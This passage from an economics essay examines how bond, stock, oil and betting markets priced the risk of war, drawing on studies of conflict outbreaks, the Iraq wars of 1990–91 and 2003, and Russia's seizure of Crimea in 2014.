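Bond investors reacted to conflicts involving the government but not to violence against civilians, which received more news coverage in the following month (about 4.3 articles a day, compared with 2.8). Bad headlines alone therefore don't explain the selling. Lenders had reason to treat the two differently, because conflicts with the government made debt restructuring more likely. Fifteen months after such a conflict began, the monthly chance that the country would restructure its debt was about 4 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.5% in the sample. Other kinds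 of violence did not raise that chance.

Investors also seem to have known which conflicts would be expensive. Rexer and colleagues estimated how much deaths, fighting near the capital and attempts to seize the state each added to a conflict's cost in national income, then used their model to predict how much further bonds should fall in each case. The actual falls were close to the predictions. They were slightly larger than predicted for the deadliest conflicts and for those over control of the state, so investors may have overreacted slightly to these.

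A country's history of conflict also mattered. The bonds of a country with no conflict in the previous ten years fell by an average of 1.5 points, while those of a country with a major conflict in each of those years did not fall. Investors in the second country's bonds had already assumed there would be fighting.

This evidence does not show that investors foresaw particular outbreaks. Neither bond prices nor the amount of news coverage changed in the days before the violence began, and coverage then rose by 175% within two days. Bond prices fell less after outbreaks that had received a lot of coverage in the previous month. But when Rexer and colleagues also accounted for deaths, location and the rebels' aims, that difference shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

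Most of these conflicts set a government against rebels or a terrorist group, such as Turkey's conflict with the Islamic State and Ethiopia's war in Tigray, so the results don't rule out that prices give warning of invasions. An armed group can launch its first attack without visible preparation, whereas an army that plans to invade a neighbour usually has to spend weeks or months moving troops and supplies to the border.

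### How far should bonds have fallen?

The core of the reply is a calculation of how far bonds would fall if investors had made no mistakes at all. In the notation of the two-state formula, it is

fall = (q_after − q_before) × (V_peace − V_war)

where q_before and q_after are investors' estimates of the chance of conflict before and after the first violence.

To find V_peace − V_war, Rexer and colleagues estimate that a country loses 5.8% of its output in each year of conflict, and they assume that bondholders lose the same share of whatever the government owes them that year. In their data, a country at peace has a 2.8% chance of conflict the next year, while a country in conflict has an 83% chance. An outbreak therefore raises the chance of conflict by 80 percentage points a year later, 64 points after two years and 11 points after ten. For a ten-year bond that pays 5.5% interest, the expected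 losses add up to about 1.8 points in today's money.

Countries were in conflict in 14% of the years from 1990 to 2020, so Rexer and colleagues set q_before, the probability investors assign to conflict before the outbreak, at 14%. If the outbreak makes investors certain of conflict, q_after is 100%, and the correct fall is (1 − 0.14) × 1.8, or about 1.55 points.

If investors had thought conflict impossible, the fall would have been 1.8 points, only a quarter of a point more. The actual fall was smaller than either figure, reaching 14% of the 1.55 points on the first day, 54% by the fifth and 76% by the fifteenth. The reaction in this sample was, if anything, too small, which suggests that investors overestimated the likelihood of conflict or underestimated its cost. Chadefaux inferred instead that they underestimated its likelihood.

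The slow start is weaker evidence of mispricing than it seems, because researchers know in hindsight that an ambush was the first incident of a long conflict, but a trader reading about it that evening did not. Selling at the end of the first day and buying back two weeks later would have gained about one point on average, before costs, but only for someone who knew which incidents would lead to long conflicts.

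Rexer and colleagues attribute the missing quarter mainly to investors slightly underestimating the cost, at 4.4% a year instead of 5.8%. They find another explanation less convincing, that after 15 days investors were still only about 80% sure a conflict was under way, because news coverage had levelled off by then. They concede that for many of the days they studied, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fully correct price.

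There are two further reasons to doubt that investors made any error. The first is that the apparent error depends on assuming that creditors lose the same share of their payments as the country loses of its income. Governments can instead protect their creditors by cutting other spending, or they can stop paying and impose losses far above 5.8%. If bondholders lose 4.4% for each year of conflict, the apparent error disappears.

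The second is the figure of 14%, which is an average over all countries. New conflicts tend to break out in countries that already have one, where the model's estimate of the chance of conflict is 83%. If about 40% of the 91 outbreaks were in such countries, the correct average for q_before would be 35%, which would fully explain the size of the fall. The results for countries with little history of violence fit this explanation. For a country at peace, q_before should be 2.8%, so bonds should fall about 1.76 points when a conflict breaks out. Bonds of countries without a recent major conflict lost nearly 2 points within 20 days.

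The reply therefore shows that Chadefaux's inference doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that investors price war correctly, because the test can't detect a moderate error in either direction. The model also accounts for peaceful years only through the 14%. The prices come from the weeks around outbreaks of fighting, so the study can't show how often bonds fell because investors feared a conflict that never came.

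### Why shares sometimes rise

A war at home is unlikely to raise bond prices much, but it can move share prices in either direction. Guidolin and La Ferrara (2010), in *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, studied 101 conflicts between 1974 and 2004 and found that national stock markets were more likely to react positively than negatively to the outbreak. The US market reacted most strongly, with unusually high returns at the start of 12% of the conflicts, or about twelve. Their test gives a false positive 5% of the time, so chance could explain about five significant results among 101 conflicts. The effect is therefore probably real, but US shares showed no detectable rise in nearly nine conflicts in ten.

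Both positive and negative reactions were more common for international conflicts than for internal ones. Large rises and large falls can cancel out in an average, so a small average effect doesn't mean that markets ignore war. Commodities reacted much more consistently to conflicts in the Middle East, where 73% of outbreaks affected oil prices.

As Rexer and colleagues point out, Guidolin and La Ferrara do not identify the mechanism behind the rises. One possible explanation is that investors had already sold before the fighting began. In *The war puzzle*, Brune, Hens and colleagues (2014) examined large international conflicts since the Second World War, using news coverage to estimate how likely each conflict was to become a war. Share prices tended to fall as war became more likely and to rise when it broke out, but they fell if the outbreak was a surprise. Earlier selling could therefore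 explain a rally at the start of a widely expected war, but it can hardly explain one at the start of an obscure civil war.

Gerald Schneider and Vera Troeger reached a compatible conclusion in *War and the World Economy* (2006), which studied how Western stock markets reacted to conflicts in Iraq, Israel and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They emphasise that the reactions depended on how far investors had anticipated an event and how severe they expected its consequences to be. The same two quantities determine the fall in bond prices in the model above.

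Like the bond studies, Guidolin and La Ferrara's study covers only conflicts that took place, 101 in all. Brune and colleagues come closer to filling this gap because they track the likelihood of war before it breaks out. But the rise in stock prices they find when a war begins does not show that investors had exaggerated the danger. Testing that would also require data on what investors earned when crises ended peacefully.

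### Threats with and without a war

Studies of threats record a threat when a government makes it, so they include threats that didn't lead to war, which samples of wars leave out.

*Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 300,000 monthly prices since 1822 to build an index of foreign-currency bonds for over 90 countries. Wars at home caused sharp losses and raised the risk of default. A war shock of one standard deviation, roughly a typical swing in the paper's measure, also lowered the return on a global portfolio of these bonds by five percentage points, so spreading money across many countries did not remove the risk. Military threats lowered the bond prices of the threatened states but not those of the states making the threats.

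Investors thus respond before any fighting. To test whether they respond by the right amount, a researcher would have to compare the probability of war implied by prices with the share of threats that led to war. For example, if threats lowered the target country's bonds by 2%, and war would lower them by 30%, prices would imply that one threat in 15 leads to war.

The difference between the two sides suggests that the likely victim's bonds are more useful as a warning than the likely attacker's, which may barely move. This may be because investors expect the fighting to take place on the victim's territory, or expect the victim to give in. Federle and colleagues see the threats as a means of economic coercion, since a government can raise a rival's borrowing costs without fighting or paying more for its own loans. Economic weapons seem to be less one-sided. *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and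 Sovereign Risk* (2026), a working paper published by BBVA Research, finds that the spreads of countries that originate geoeconomic shocks widen too.

Monthly prices are poorly suited to measuring a lead time of days. London's alarm in 1914 lasted about a week, so the warning and the outbreak of war could easily fall between two consecutive monthly observations. An index going back to 1822 can still show that threats matter.

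### Newspaper reports of danger

Rumours of war are harder to count than threats, so economists usually rely on newspapers. *Geopolitical risk and emerging market sovereign risk premia* (Gamboa-Estrada and Romero, 2026) compares a newspaper index with CDS premiums and bond spreads in 13 emerging economies from January 2005 to October 2025. The index, created by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, measures the share of articles in ten large newspapers that mention wars, terrorism and international tension. One part covers threats, such as military build-ups, and another covers acts, such as the start of a war or a terrorist attack.

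They conclude that markets react more to threats than to acts, but their estimates differ noticeably only for bonds. A rise of one standard deviation in the threat index widened bond spreads by 5.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while the same rise in the index of acts widened them by 2.3, which was not statistically significant. For CDS premiums, the figures were nearly the same, at 5.0 and 4.8. Even the difference for bonds is uncertain, because it is only about 1.5 times its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) if the two estimates are independent, and researchers normally look for a ratio of about two.

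Gamboa-Estrada and Romero cautiously say that the pattern is consistent with anticipation. If investors have already sold on the threat, the act itself should move prices less. But their index covers the whole world, and their panel excludes Russia, Ukraine and Israel, so they mostly measured how tension elsewhere affects borrowing costs in countries such as Brazil, Poland and Malaysia. Brazil's spread can widen because investors everywhere have become more cautious, even if nobody expects a war in Brazil.

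The effects are also small. A one-standard-deviation rise in the overall index added 5.7 basis points to CDS premiums. If a default would cost creditors 60%, that is about a 0.1 percentage point higher risk of default a year. The true effect may be larger, because the estimates control for the average movement of spreads in the other 12 countries, which partly removes the effect of a global scare that raised every country's spread.

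CDS premiums continued to rise for about three months, to a peak of roughly 10 basis points, before the effect faded. Investors may have been slow to learn, as Rexer and colleagues found after outbreaks of fighting, or one tense month may tend to lead to another, with fresh news each time. Gamboa-Estrada and Romero also estimate that the same rise in tension would have moved CDS premiums much less in the financial conditions of December 2021 than in those of June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A widening of 10 basis points therefore does not always reflect the same change in the perceived odds of war.

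The index covers quiet months and empty threats as well as wars, so this study avoids selecting only the cases that ended badly. But Gamboa-Estrada and Romero measure how far spreads move when tension rises. They don't calculate how often war follows a move in spreads, which is needed to count false alarms.

*War Discourse and Disaster Premia*, a study of 7 million New York Times articles from 160 years, comes closer to testing whether investors fear war by the right amount, because it covers peace as well as war and uses only the information available at each date. When the newspaper wrote more about war, US shares later earned higher returns, while short-term government bonds and the bonds of solid companies earned lower ones. In other words, shares tended to be cheap at those times and safe bonds expensive. War coverage explained only 1.35% of the variation in share returns. Investors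 may have been too frightened, or they may have demanded higher returns for taking the risk. Neither explanation fits the idea that investors habitually underestimate war, though the two findings can both be true if investors worry too much about wars in the headlines and too little about other wars.

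## How did markets price the wars with Iraq, in 1990–91 and 2003?

A fall in a bond's price reflects both the chance of a war and its expected cost, and the studies of many wars could not separate the two. The data for the wars with Iraq are better. Crude oil options traded in New York throughout the crisis of 1990–91, and their prices show both how bad an outcome traders feared and how likely they thought it was. From September 2002, people could also bet directly on the fall of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. The wars also allow a comparison between a surprise attack and attacks that came with warning. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 caught most governments unprepared, whereas the American-led attacks of January 1991 and March 2003 came after months of public threats and a final deadline.

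### Oil before the invasion of Kuwait

A barrel of West Texas Intermediate, the benchmark American crude, cost about $17 at the start of July 1990. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, puts the price at $21.59 shortly before the invasion. Oil cost about $28 by 6 August and reached $40 in the third week of October.

The rise in the oil price in July may reflect expectations of tighter supply rather than of an invasion. Iraq spent the second half of the month threatening Kuwait. It accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of pushing down the price by pumping more than the quotas set by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. On 27 July OPEC's members agreed on firmer limits and raised their target price from $18 to $21 a barrel. A trader who thought that Kuwait would now obey the limits had a reason to pay $21 even if he was sure that Iraq would never attack.

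In the two-state formula, the implied chance of invasion depends heavily on the assumed peacetime price. Assuming oil would cost $28 after an invasion and $17 without any fear of war, a price of $21.59 implied a 42% chance of invasion. If the OPEC agreement alone would have raised the peacetime price to $21, the implied chance was only 8%. The second figure is probably more accurate, since the price settled so close to the new target, but the agreement might not have held. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysts' Crisis Scenarios Gauge Oil Price Directions*, a survey from that autumn, analysts generally expected about $20 if Iraq withdrew peacefully. Using that as the peacetime price gives an implied chance of 20%.

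Some American intelligence officers were more worried. On 25 July Charles Allen, whose job was to warn the government of coming wars, put the chance of Iraqi military action against Kuwait at about 60%, and on 1 August he warned that an attack was imminent. A trader who shared his estimate, and expected oil to cost $28 after an invasion and $21 otherwise, would have paid about $25.

This gap does not prove that traders mispriced the risk. Allen had secret satellite photographs and still failed to convince most of his superiors. Arab leaders were assuring Washington that Iraq was bluffing. Allen's 60% estimate also covered smaller operations, such as seizing a border oilfield, which would have taken little oil off the market. Oil reached $28 only as the United Nations imposed an embargo on Iraqi and Kuwaiti exports, which even a trader who knew the invasion date could easily have failed to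 foresee. US shares also fell, by about 5.7% within a week according to Brune and colleagues, so stock investors had not been close to certain of an invasion either.

### Three outcomes in one price

After the invasion, traders had to price several possible outcomes. Iraq might withdraw, the stand-off might drag on, or a war might damage Saudi Arabia's oilfields. Suppose oil would cost $20, $30 or $55 in these cases, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted average is $30. But the futures price would also be $30 if everyone were certain of a long stand-off, so that price alone can't show whether anyone fears a disaster.

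Option prices can be used to work out both the chance of a high oil price and how high it would be. In the first case, a call with a strike of $45 has a 20% chance of paying $10, so it should cost $2. A call with a strike of $50 has the same chance of paying $5, so it should cost $1. Someone who sees only these two prices can work backwards. Raising the strike by $5 cuts the payoff by $5 but the price by only $1, so the chance of a payoff is one in five. The $2 option must then pay $10 when it pays off, which means that oil would cost $55.

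Real outcomes are ranges rather than single prices. Melick and Thomas (1997), in *Recovering an Asset's Implied PDF from Option Prices*, therefore gave each of the three outcomes its own curve, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve with a long tail towards high prices). Their estimate of the chance of each future oil price f was the weighted sum

g(f) = π₁ · g₁(f) + π₂ · g₂(f) + π₃ · g₃(f)

The weights π add up to 1 and are the probabilities of the three outcomes. When the curves lie far apart, the combined distribution has several peaks. For each trading day, Melick and Thomas chose the weights, centres and widths that best reproduced the observed option prices. Buyers could exercise these options before they expired, which made them worth more than a bet on the final price alone. So they derived the lowest and highest possible prices for an option with this feature and estimated from the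 data where between them the price lay.

The usual method at the time assumed a single lognormal curve. In the working-paper version, *Using Options Prices to Infer PDF's for Asset Prices*, Melick and Thomas compared this method with the mixture for seven futures contracts and found that the mixture fitted the data better. The single curve tended to exaggerate the chance that oil would rise by a quarter or more, and understate how high it would go if it did. To fit the high prices of options that insured against a disaster, a single curve has to become wider everywhere, which puts too much weight on moderately high oil prices and too little on extreme ones. According to the mixture, traders expected oil to cost around $50–60 after a major disruption. Commentators were predicting roughly the same, although some analysts in the trade press went as high as $80 for an all-out war.

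The estimates also responded sensibly to news. On 25 October 1990 the Financial Times reported that Iraqi forces had attached explosives to 300 of Kuwait's 1,000 oil wells. The distribution widened sharply, and the mixture now put noticeable probability on oil prices above $60.

These are risk-neutral probabilities, so they could overstate how likely traders thought the outcomes were. Melick and Thomas cite earlier research that found no predictable drift in oil futures prices, so the correction for risk could be small.

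Lawrence Haar sees the same crisis differently in the Cato Institute's *Good Money after Bad*, where he argues against keeping a strategic oil reserve. Using options on Brent crude, the European benchmark, he finds that traders put more weight on falling prices than on rising ones and considered a disruption unlikely. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since an outcome with a 20% chance is unlikely but still worth insuring against. Haar also concludes that traders were right because no lasting disruption followed, but one good outcome can't show that they were.

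Any estimate of extreme prices also depends on the method, because few traders buy options with very distant strikes and researchers have to fill in the ends of the price distribution by assumption. In *Generating Options-Implied Probability Densities to Understand Oil Market Events*, Datta, Londono and Ross (2014) fitted such distributions to later oil options in several ways. Their measures of lopsidedness and of extreme outcomes changed much more with the method than simpler measures did.

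### Why oil collapsed when the bombing started

In December 1990 and early January 1991, the oil price was a doubtful guide to the world's expectations about the outbreak of war, though the Dallas Fed calls it a "faithful barometer" of them. Oil fell back to an average of about $27 even as war got closer, with the United Nations having given Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. Other OPEC countries had raised their output so much that, according to a European industry association, the world had more crude oil than before the crisis.

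Traders did respond in the last days before the war. Oil rose by as much as $4.71 to $32 on 14 January, after the UN secretary-general's peace mission to Baghdad failed. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that many traders now felt war was inevitable. Futures closed at $32 again on 16 January, shortly before the news of the first air strikes.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil Prices Log Record Plunge Despite War Start* (1991) describes what happened next. Dealers first paid up to $40 for immediate delivery. Then reports said that the strikes had gone well, that Iraq had barely responded and that the Saudi oil facilities were safe. The United States and its allies also announced they would make 2.5 million barrels a day available, mostly from emergency stocks. On 17 January futures closed at $21.44, a third lower than the day before and almost exactly where they had been before Iraq invaded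 Kuwait.

A fall this large, on the first full day of a war that traders had thought inevitable, suggests that they were nearly sure of war but did not know what kind of war it would be. If oil would trade at $21.44 after a good outcome and at $50–60 after a bad one, as the options suggested, the price of $32 implied a 27–37% chance of a major disruption. This estimate is probably a little high, because the emergency stocks also lowered the price. Still, most of the extra $10 on 16 January reflected the risk of damage to the oilfields, and it disappeared once the danger had passed.

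US shares rose by 3.7% on the same day. Shareholders had evidently also allowed for a worse war than the one that began. Shares moved much less than oil because a company's value depends on many years of profits, and even a severe oil shock might have lasted only a year or two. Neither reaction shows that investors had been too pessimistic.

### A contract on Saddam Hussein

In 2002 Tradesports, a betting exchange in Dublin, began selling contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. A price of $7.50 implied a 75% chance that he would be out by then. Leigh and colleagues called these contracts "Saddam Securities" and used their prices to measure the chance of war. They published their estimates before the invasion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) stress in *Using Markets to Inform Policy*, which reviews the study, that almost all earlier research of this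 kind had been retrospective.

By early February 2003 the June contract had attracted only $78,351 in total, while futures on the S&P 500, the main index of US shares, were trading at a rate of $900 billion a month. Because the betting market was so small, Leigh and colleagues compared the contract's price with the "Saddameter", a daily estimate of the odds of invasion by the journalist William Saletan, who did not know the market existed. The correlation was 0.88. They also found no simple way to profit from the contract by using its past price changes.

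The contracts were bets on whether Saddam would fall by a given date, which is not quite the same as betting on war. In early 2003, Investment Executive's *Betting on War's Outcome* put the odds of his removal at 37% by the end of March, 63% by the end of April and 80% by the end of June. The March figure had fallen from almost 49% around Christmas, while the June figure had risen since November. Bettors had become more confident of a war but expected it later. The invasion began on 20 March, but Baghdad did not fall until 9 April, so the March contract paid nothing.

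Leigh and colleagues then estimated how oil and shares moved when the chance of war changed. Their basic equation was

change in price = β · change in the chance of war + other news

where β is the effect of going from no chance of war to certainty. They estimated it over several intervals, and for oil they included a measure of the crisis in Venezuela.

| How they compared the prices | Oil, for each 10-point rise in the chance of war | S&P 500, for each 10-point rise |
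|---|---|---|
| Levels | +$0.92 | −2.6% |
| Changes from one trade to the next, often a day | +$0.54 | −0.35% (not significant) |
| Changes over 5 days | +$1.12 | −1.45% |
| Changes over 10 days | +$1.05 | −1.97% |
| Changes over 20 days | +$1.31 | −1.85% |

The first row may exaggerate the link, because two series that wander without a fixed average can drift together by chance. The second row is probably too low, because the betting market was slow to absorb news and its price jumped between buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices. Leigh and colleagues preferred the five-day changes, which imply that war would raise the price of oil by about $10 and lower US shares by about 15%.

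### Working the numbers through

On 21 November 2002 the June contract implied a 37% chance that Saddam would fall, and on 6 February 2003 it implied 75%. At 0.145% a point, that 38-point rise should have lowered the S&P 500 by 5.5%. The index fell about 10%, from 934 to 838, so by this estimate the rising chance of war accounted for roughly half of the decline.

The same arithmetic gives a forecast for oil. With the chance of war at 75% and oil at $35, three-quarters of the $10 effect, or $7.50, was already in the price. Oil should therefore fall to $27.50 if war were ruled out and rise to $37.50 if it became certain.

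According to Engineering News-Record, oil peaked on 12 March, when war was nearly certain, at $37.83, almost exactly the price the calculation had predicted. It then fell below $29 in about a week, close to the price Leigh and colleagues had projected for peace. An oil analyst quoted there attributed the fall to promises by OPEC and the US government to make up for any lost supply, which traders had heard for months but only then took seriously. As in 1991, the extra $10 turned out to be mostly insurance against a damaging war. One group of experts had expected oil to average $26 in 2003 if the invasion went smoothly, $37 in an intermediate case and $60 if fighting spread to other oil producers.

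For shares, Leigh and colleagues used options to find out how the average loss of 15% was spread over possible wars. They first estimated how the price of a bet on each level of the S&P 500 changed with the chance of war. They used these relationships to project two distributions, one for certain peace and one for certain war. Finally, they looked for the range of war losses that would turn the first distribution into the second:

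index with war = index without war + effect of war

They found a 70% chance that war would lower shares by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall of 15–30% and a 10% chance of a larger one. Taking the midpoints of the first two ranges, and 40% for the last, gives an average fall of 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 40, or about 14%. This is close to the 15% from the regressions. Part of that 15% is compensation for risk.

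If the full 15% loss was in prices when the war began, there was a 70% chance that the war would turn out milder than prices implied and that shares would rise. Justin Wolfers, a co-author of the study, estimated in The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War* that 95% of the effect was in prices by mid-March, costing shareholders $1.1 trillion. By mid-July the S&P 500 was about 14% above its level on the eve of the invasion. The direction and size of the rise fit the forecast, though Congress had also cut taxes in May and the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates in June.

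The 15% estimate is very uncertain. The margin of error around the five-day estimate runs from about 3% to 26%. The data cover less than five months, so they contain only four or five separate 20-day periods, even though the 20-day result looks more convincing because it explained 30% of the movement in shares. The chance of war stayed between 37% and 80% in the sample, so the effects of certain peace and certain war are both extrapolations. The method also gives an absurd result for Turkey, where a 10-point rise in the chance of war went with a 6.6% fall in shares. This implies that a certain war would have cut their value by two-thirds.

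The 15% loss was also hard to explain. Economic models suggested that the war would cost at most about 2% of national income, and traders in oil futures expected the oil shock to be short. Yields on US government bonds fell as war became more likely, which by itself should have raised share prices by about 15%. Compensation for the extra risk accounted for only 2 to 4 percentage points of the fall. Leigh and colleagues concluded that investors must have expected much lower profits for other reasons, such as terrorism or damaged trade relations. Investors may instead have overestimated how bad the war would be for American companies. The later rally fits both explanations, because shares would have risen after a successful invasion in either case.

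### Measuring war risk without a probability

Rigobon and Sack (2003), in *The Effects of War Risk on U.S. Financial Markets*, studied the same months without using the betting market. Their method requires only a list of days with important war news, which does not have to be classified as good or bad. They assume that prices swing more on those days and that the war news causes the additional swings.

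In the simplest version, with two assets, the daily changes are

oil = a · w + u
shares = b · w + v

where w is news about the war, a and b are its effects, and u and v are everything else. Suppose that w varies more on war-news days and that the behaviour of u and v stays the same. Subtracting an ordinary day's variances and covariances from those of a war-news day then removes u and v, even if some other news, such as a report on the economy, affects both assets. What remains depends only on a, b and w.

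In an invented example, the variance of oil is 9 on war-news days and 5 on other days, and its covariance with shares is −3 on war-news days and −1 on other days. The differences are 4 and −2, so b/a is −2/4, which means that war news that raises oil by 1% lowers shares by 0.5%. War news must also account for at least 4/9 of the variance of oil on war-news days.

Rigobon and Sack applied the method to nine US financial variables. More war risk lowered share prices, the dollar and government bond yields, and raised the price of oil and the yield spreads of riskier companies. They attributed "a considerable portion" of the variance over the ten weeks before the invasion to war risk. In a later version, they extended the period to the arrival of coalition forces in central Baghdad and reached the same conclusion. Corallo (2005) applied the method to both wars with Iraq, in Italy as well as the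 United States.

The agreement with Leigh and colleagues is reassuring, because an error in the thinly traded betting contract could not have affected this second estimate. But both studies cover the same few months, and neither would reveal whether investors had exaggerated the danger throughout. Rigobon and Sack's method also gives only relative effects. It shows how far shares move when war news moves oil by 1%, but not how far a 10-point rise in the chance of war moves shares or oil. Its estimates would also be wrong if other news was more dramatic on the days when war made the headlines.

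After the fighting started, a Las Vegas Sun report, *Think Saddam Hussein's Days Are Numbered?*, gave Saddam only a one-in-three chance of still being in power at the end of April. In *Political News and Stock Prices*, Yakov Amihud and Avi Wohl (2004) compared the prices of betting contracts on his removal with share prices. They found that before the invasion, shares tended to fall when his removal became more likely, because this meant war was more likely. During the war, shares rose on the same news because it meant the war would end sooner.

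### The war puzzle

Brune and colleagues found that shares fall as a war grows likelier but rise when it starts, which they call the "war puzzle". If a rising chance of war lowers prices, they should fall slightly further when that chance goes from 99% to 100%. They studied the six wars that cost the United States most, from the Second World War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and split two of them into separate outbreaks. Economists also use "war puzzle" for an unrelated finding, that US share prices fluctuate less in wartime.

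To track the chance of war before betting markets existed, the researchers counted New York Times articles containing "war" and the country's name. They checked this measure against the Saddameter for 2002–03. A one-point rise in the Saddameter was associated with a 1.1-point fall in the S&P 500. With the index near 870, this implies a loss of about 13% if war became certain, close to the estimate of Leigh and colleagues. To find a jump at the outbreak, they compared the index's average level in the 25 trading days before and after each possible date, and chose the date where a single step best fitted the data.

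| Outbreak | Shares as war grew likelier | Shares at the start | Best-fitting date of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1939 | Fell | Rose | 4 days after the invasion of Poland |
| Vietnam, 1965 | Fell | Rose | 15 April |
| Desert Storm, January 1991 | Fell | Rose | 18 days after the bombing began |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Too little data | Rose | 5 days after the first air strikes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Fell | Rose | 2 days before the invasion |
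| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Surprise | Fell nearly 3% in a day | – |
| Korea, 1950 | Surprise | Fell nearly 5% | – |
| Kuwait, August 1990 | Surprise | Fell about 5.7% in a week | – |

The two-state formula predicts the falls after surprises, because q jumps from a low value to 1. The evidence for the rises is weaker than it looks, because a procedure that searches for a step will find one in almost any series that drifts, as Brune and colleagues acknowledge. They match the Vietnam jump to a bombing raid in April 1965, but American planes had been bombing North Vietnam regularly since early March. For the Iraq war, the best date was 7 March in Japan, 7 April in Germany and 25 February for an index of European shares, so investors in different countries were apparently not reacting to the same event. LeCompte adds in *War and Stock Market Returns* that an investor at the time could not have known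 when the tense period before a war began or ended.

Brune and colleagues consider several explanations and reject most of them. They rule out military spending because German shares also rose in 2003, though Germany stayed out of the war. They also reject a dislike of unknown odds, which should never make an uncertain situation look worse than its worst possible outcome. If investors had been waiting to learn whether to buy shares suited to war or to peace, arms makers should have gained most at the outbreak, but airlines did.

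The explanation they are left with is that investors dislike variance. Let p be the chance of war, D the loss it would cause and α the strength of this dislike. The variance of a gamble between peace and war is p(1 − p)D², so investors will value shares at

V = V_peace − p · D − α · p(1 − p) · D²

(Brune and colleagues print (1 − p)² instead of p(1 − p), which must be a slip, because the variance would then not be zero when peace is certain.) Uncertainty is greatest when war and peace are equally likely, and it vanishes when war is certain. If α is large enough, shares can therefore gain as p approaches 1.

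This explanation works in principle, but it doesn't fit the numbers. If k = α · D, shares are cheapest when the chance of war, p, is ½ + 1/(2k), and by the time war is certain they have recovered a fraction (k − 1)²/(4k) of D. In March 2003 the S&P 500 recovered about 48 points, or nearly 6%, which is more than a third of the estimated 15% loss. A recovery of one-third requires k = 3, and shares should then have started to rise once the chance of war passed 67%. But the chance was already 75% on 6 February, and the index still fell from 838 that day to 801 on 11 March as war came closer. If the turning point is instead at 95%, the recovery is only 0.3% of the loss, too small to notice.

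The theory also fails the test that Brune and colleagues applied to the explanation based on dislike of unknown odds. The theory implies that share prices can fall below what they would be if war were certain. Anyone could then buy shares and profit whether or not war came, at least if war and peace were the only two possibilities.

Leigh and colleagues gave a simpler answer before the invasion of Iraq, which is that once war is nearly certain, the main news left is what kind of war it will be. Brune and colleagues reject a related explanation, that shares rise because investors expect a quick end, partly because hardly anyone expected one in 1939. But shares can rise if the war just looks less bad for American companies than investors had feared, and in 1939 the United States was neutral and could sell to both sides' trading partners.

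The estimates for 2003 put the chance of a rally at 70%. If this held for each of the five expected wars in the table, shares would have risen in all five about 17% of the time, so the run of rises is not very surprising. If a rally and a fall were equally likely, five rallies in a row would happen only 3% of the time.

The S&P 500 rose by 9% between 11 and 19 March 2003, before the fighting began, so news from the battlefield can't have caused the rise. Oil prices were falling in the same week, and investors may have concluded from promises of extra supply that the economic damage would be limited. They may also have been too frightened at the start of March. To choose between these explanations, we would need evidence from crises that ended peacefully. The United States and Iraq had two such crises, in October 1994, when Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait and withdrew them, and in February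 1998, when a last-minute agreement on weapons inspections averted American air strikes.

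## Was Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 in prices beforehand?

Investors had a few days' warning at most before Russia took Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula with a largely Russian population, compared with months of public threats before the attacks on Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Russian shares fell slightly in the last days of February 2014 and then by more than 10% on Monday 3 March, the first trading day after Russia's parliament authorised the use of force. Ukrainian bonds had been cheap for months, but Ukraine was also running out of money, which could explain their low prices.

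The crisis began on 21 November 2013, when President Viktor Yanukovych's government suspended work on a trade and political agreement with the European Union. Protesters filled central Kyiv, and about a hundred people died in clashes that peaked between 18 and 20 February 2014. Ukraine's parliament removed Yanukovych on 22 February. Armed men without insignia seized government buildings in Crimea on 27 February. On Saturday 1 March, the upper house of Russia's parliament allowed President Vladimir Putin to send troops into Ukraine. Crimea voted to join Russia on 16 March, in a referendum that most countries consider illegal, and Putin signed the annexation two days later. *The Economic Costs of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023) dates the war in the Donbas, Ukraine's far east, from April, when armed groups under Russian command took over the cities of Donetsk and Luhansk.

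The table shows how prices moved around these dates. The MICEX, Moscow's main share index, is in roubles. The CDS column gives the yearly cost of insuring Ukraine's debt for five years, in basis points. Several figures are calculated from the next day's percentage change.

| 2014 | Event | Ukrainian CDS | Hryvnias per dollar | MICEX | Roubles per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Feb | Deadly clashes in Kyiv | 1,325 | 9.0 | – | – |
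| 21 Feb | Yanukovych and the opposition reach a deal | 1,250 | – | – | – |
| 25–26 Feb | Yanukovych gone; Russia announces military exercises | under 1,000 | 10.6 | 1,469 | – |
| 27 Feb | Armed men seize buildings in Crimea | – | – | 1,448 | 36.1 |
| 28 Feb | Last trading day before the authorisation | – | – | 1,445 | 35.8 |
| 3 March | First trading day after it | 1,218 | – | 1,289 | 36.5 |
| 4 March | Putin calls force a last resort | 1,110 | – | 1,356 | 36.1 |
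| 14 March | Last trading day before the referendum | – | – | 1,237 | 36.6 |
| 18 March | Putin signs the annexation | – | – | about 1,335 | – |

### A few days' warning in Moscow

On 27 February, with gunmen already inside Crimea's government buildings, the MICEX fell only 1.4%. The Moscow Times' *Markets Feel Repercussions of Ukraine Turmoil* (2014) quotes a note from that day by Dmitry Polevoy, an economist at the bank ING. He thought Western reports of a possible intervention were weakening the rouble, but that Russia was "not considering this option seriously".

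The following Monday the MICEX fell 10.8%. The state-run bank VTB lost 18% and the gas company Gazprom 13.5% (d'Amora, 2014, *Ruble and Stocks Tumble on Ukraine Turmoil*). Reuters' *Russian markets take fright on Putin threat to Ukraine* (2014) put the loss of market value at $58.4 billion, more than Russia had spent on the Sochi Winter Olympics. The rouble fell by only about 2%, but this understates how many people wanted to sell, because the central bank had raised its interest rate from 5.5% to 7% and sold some $10 billion of reserves to support the currency.

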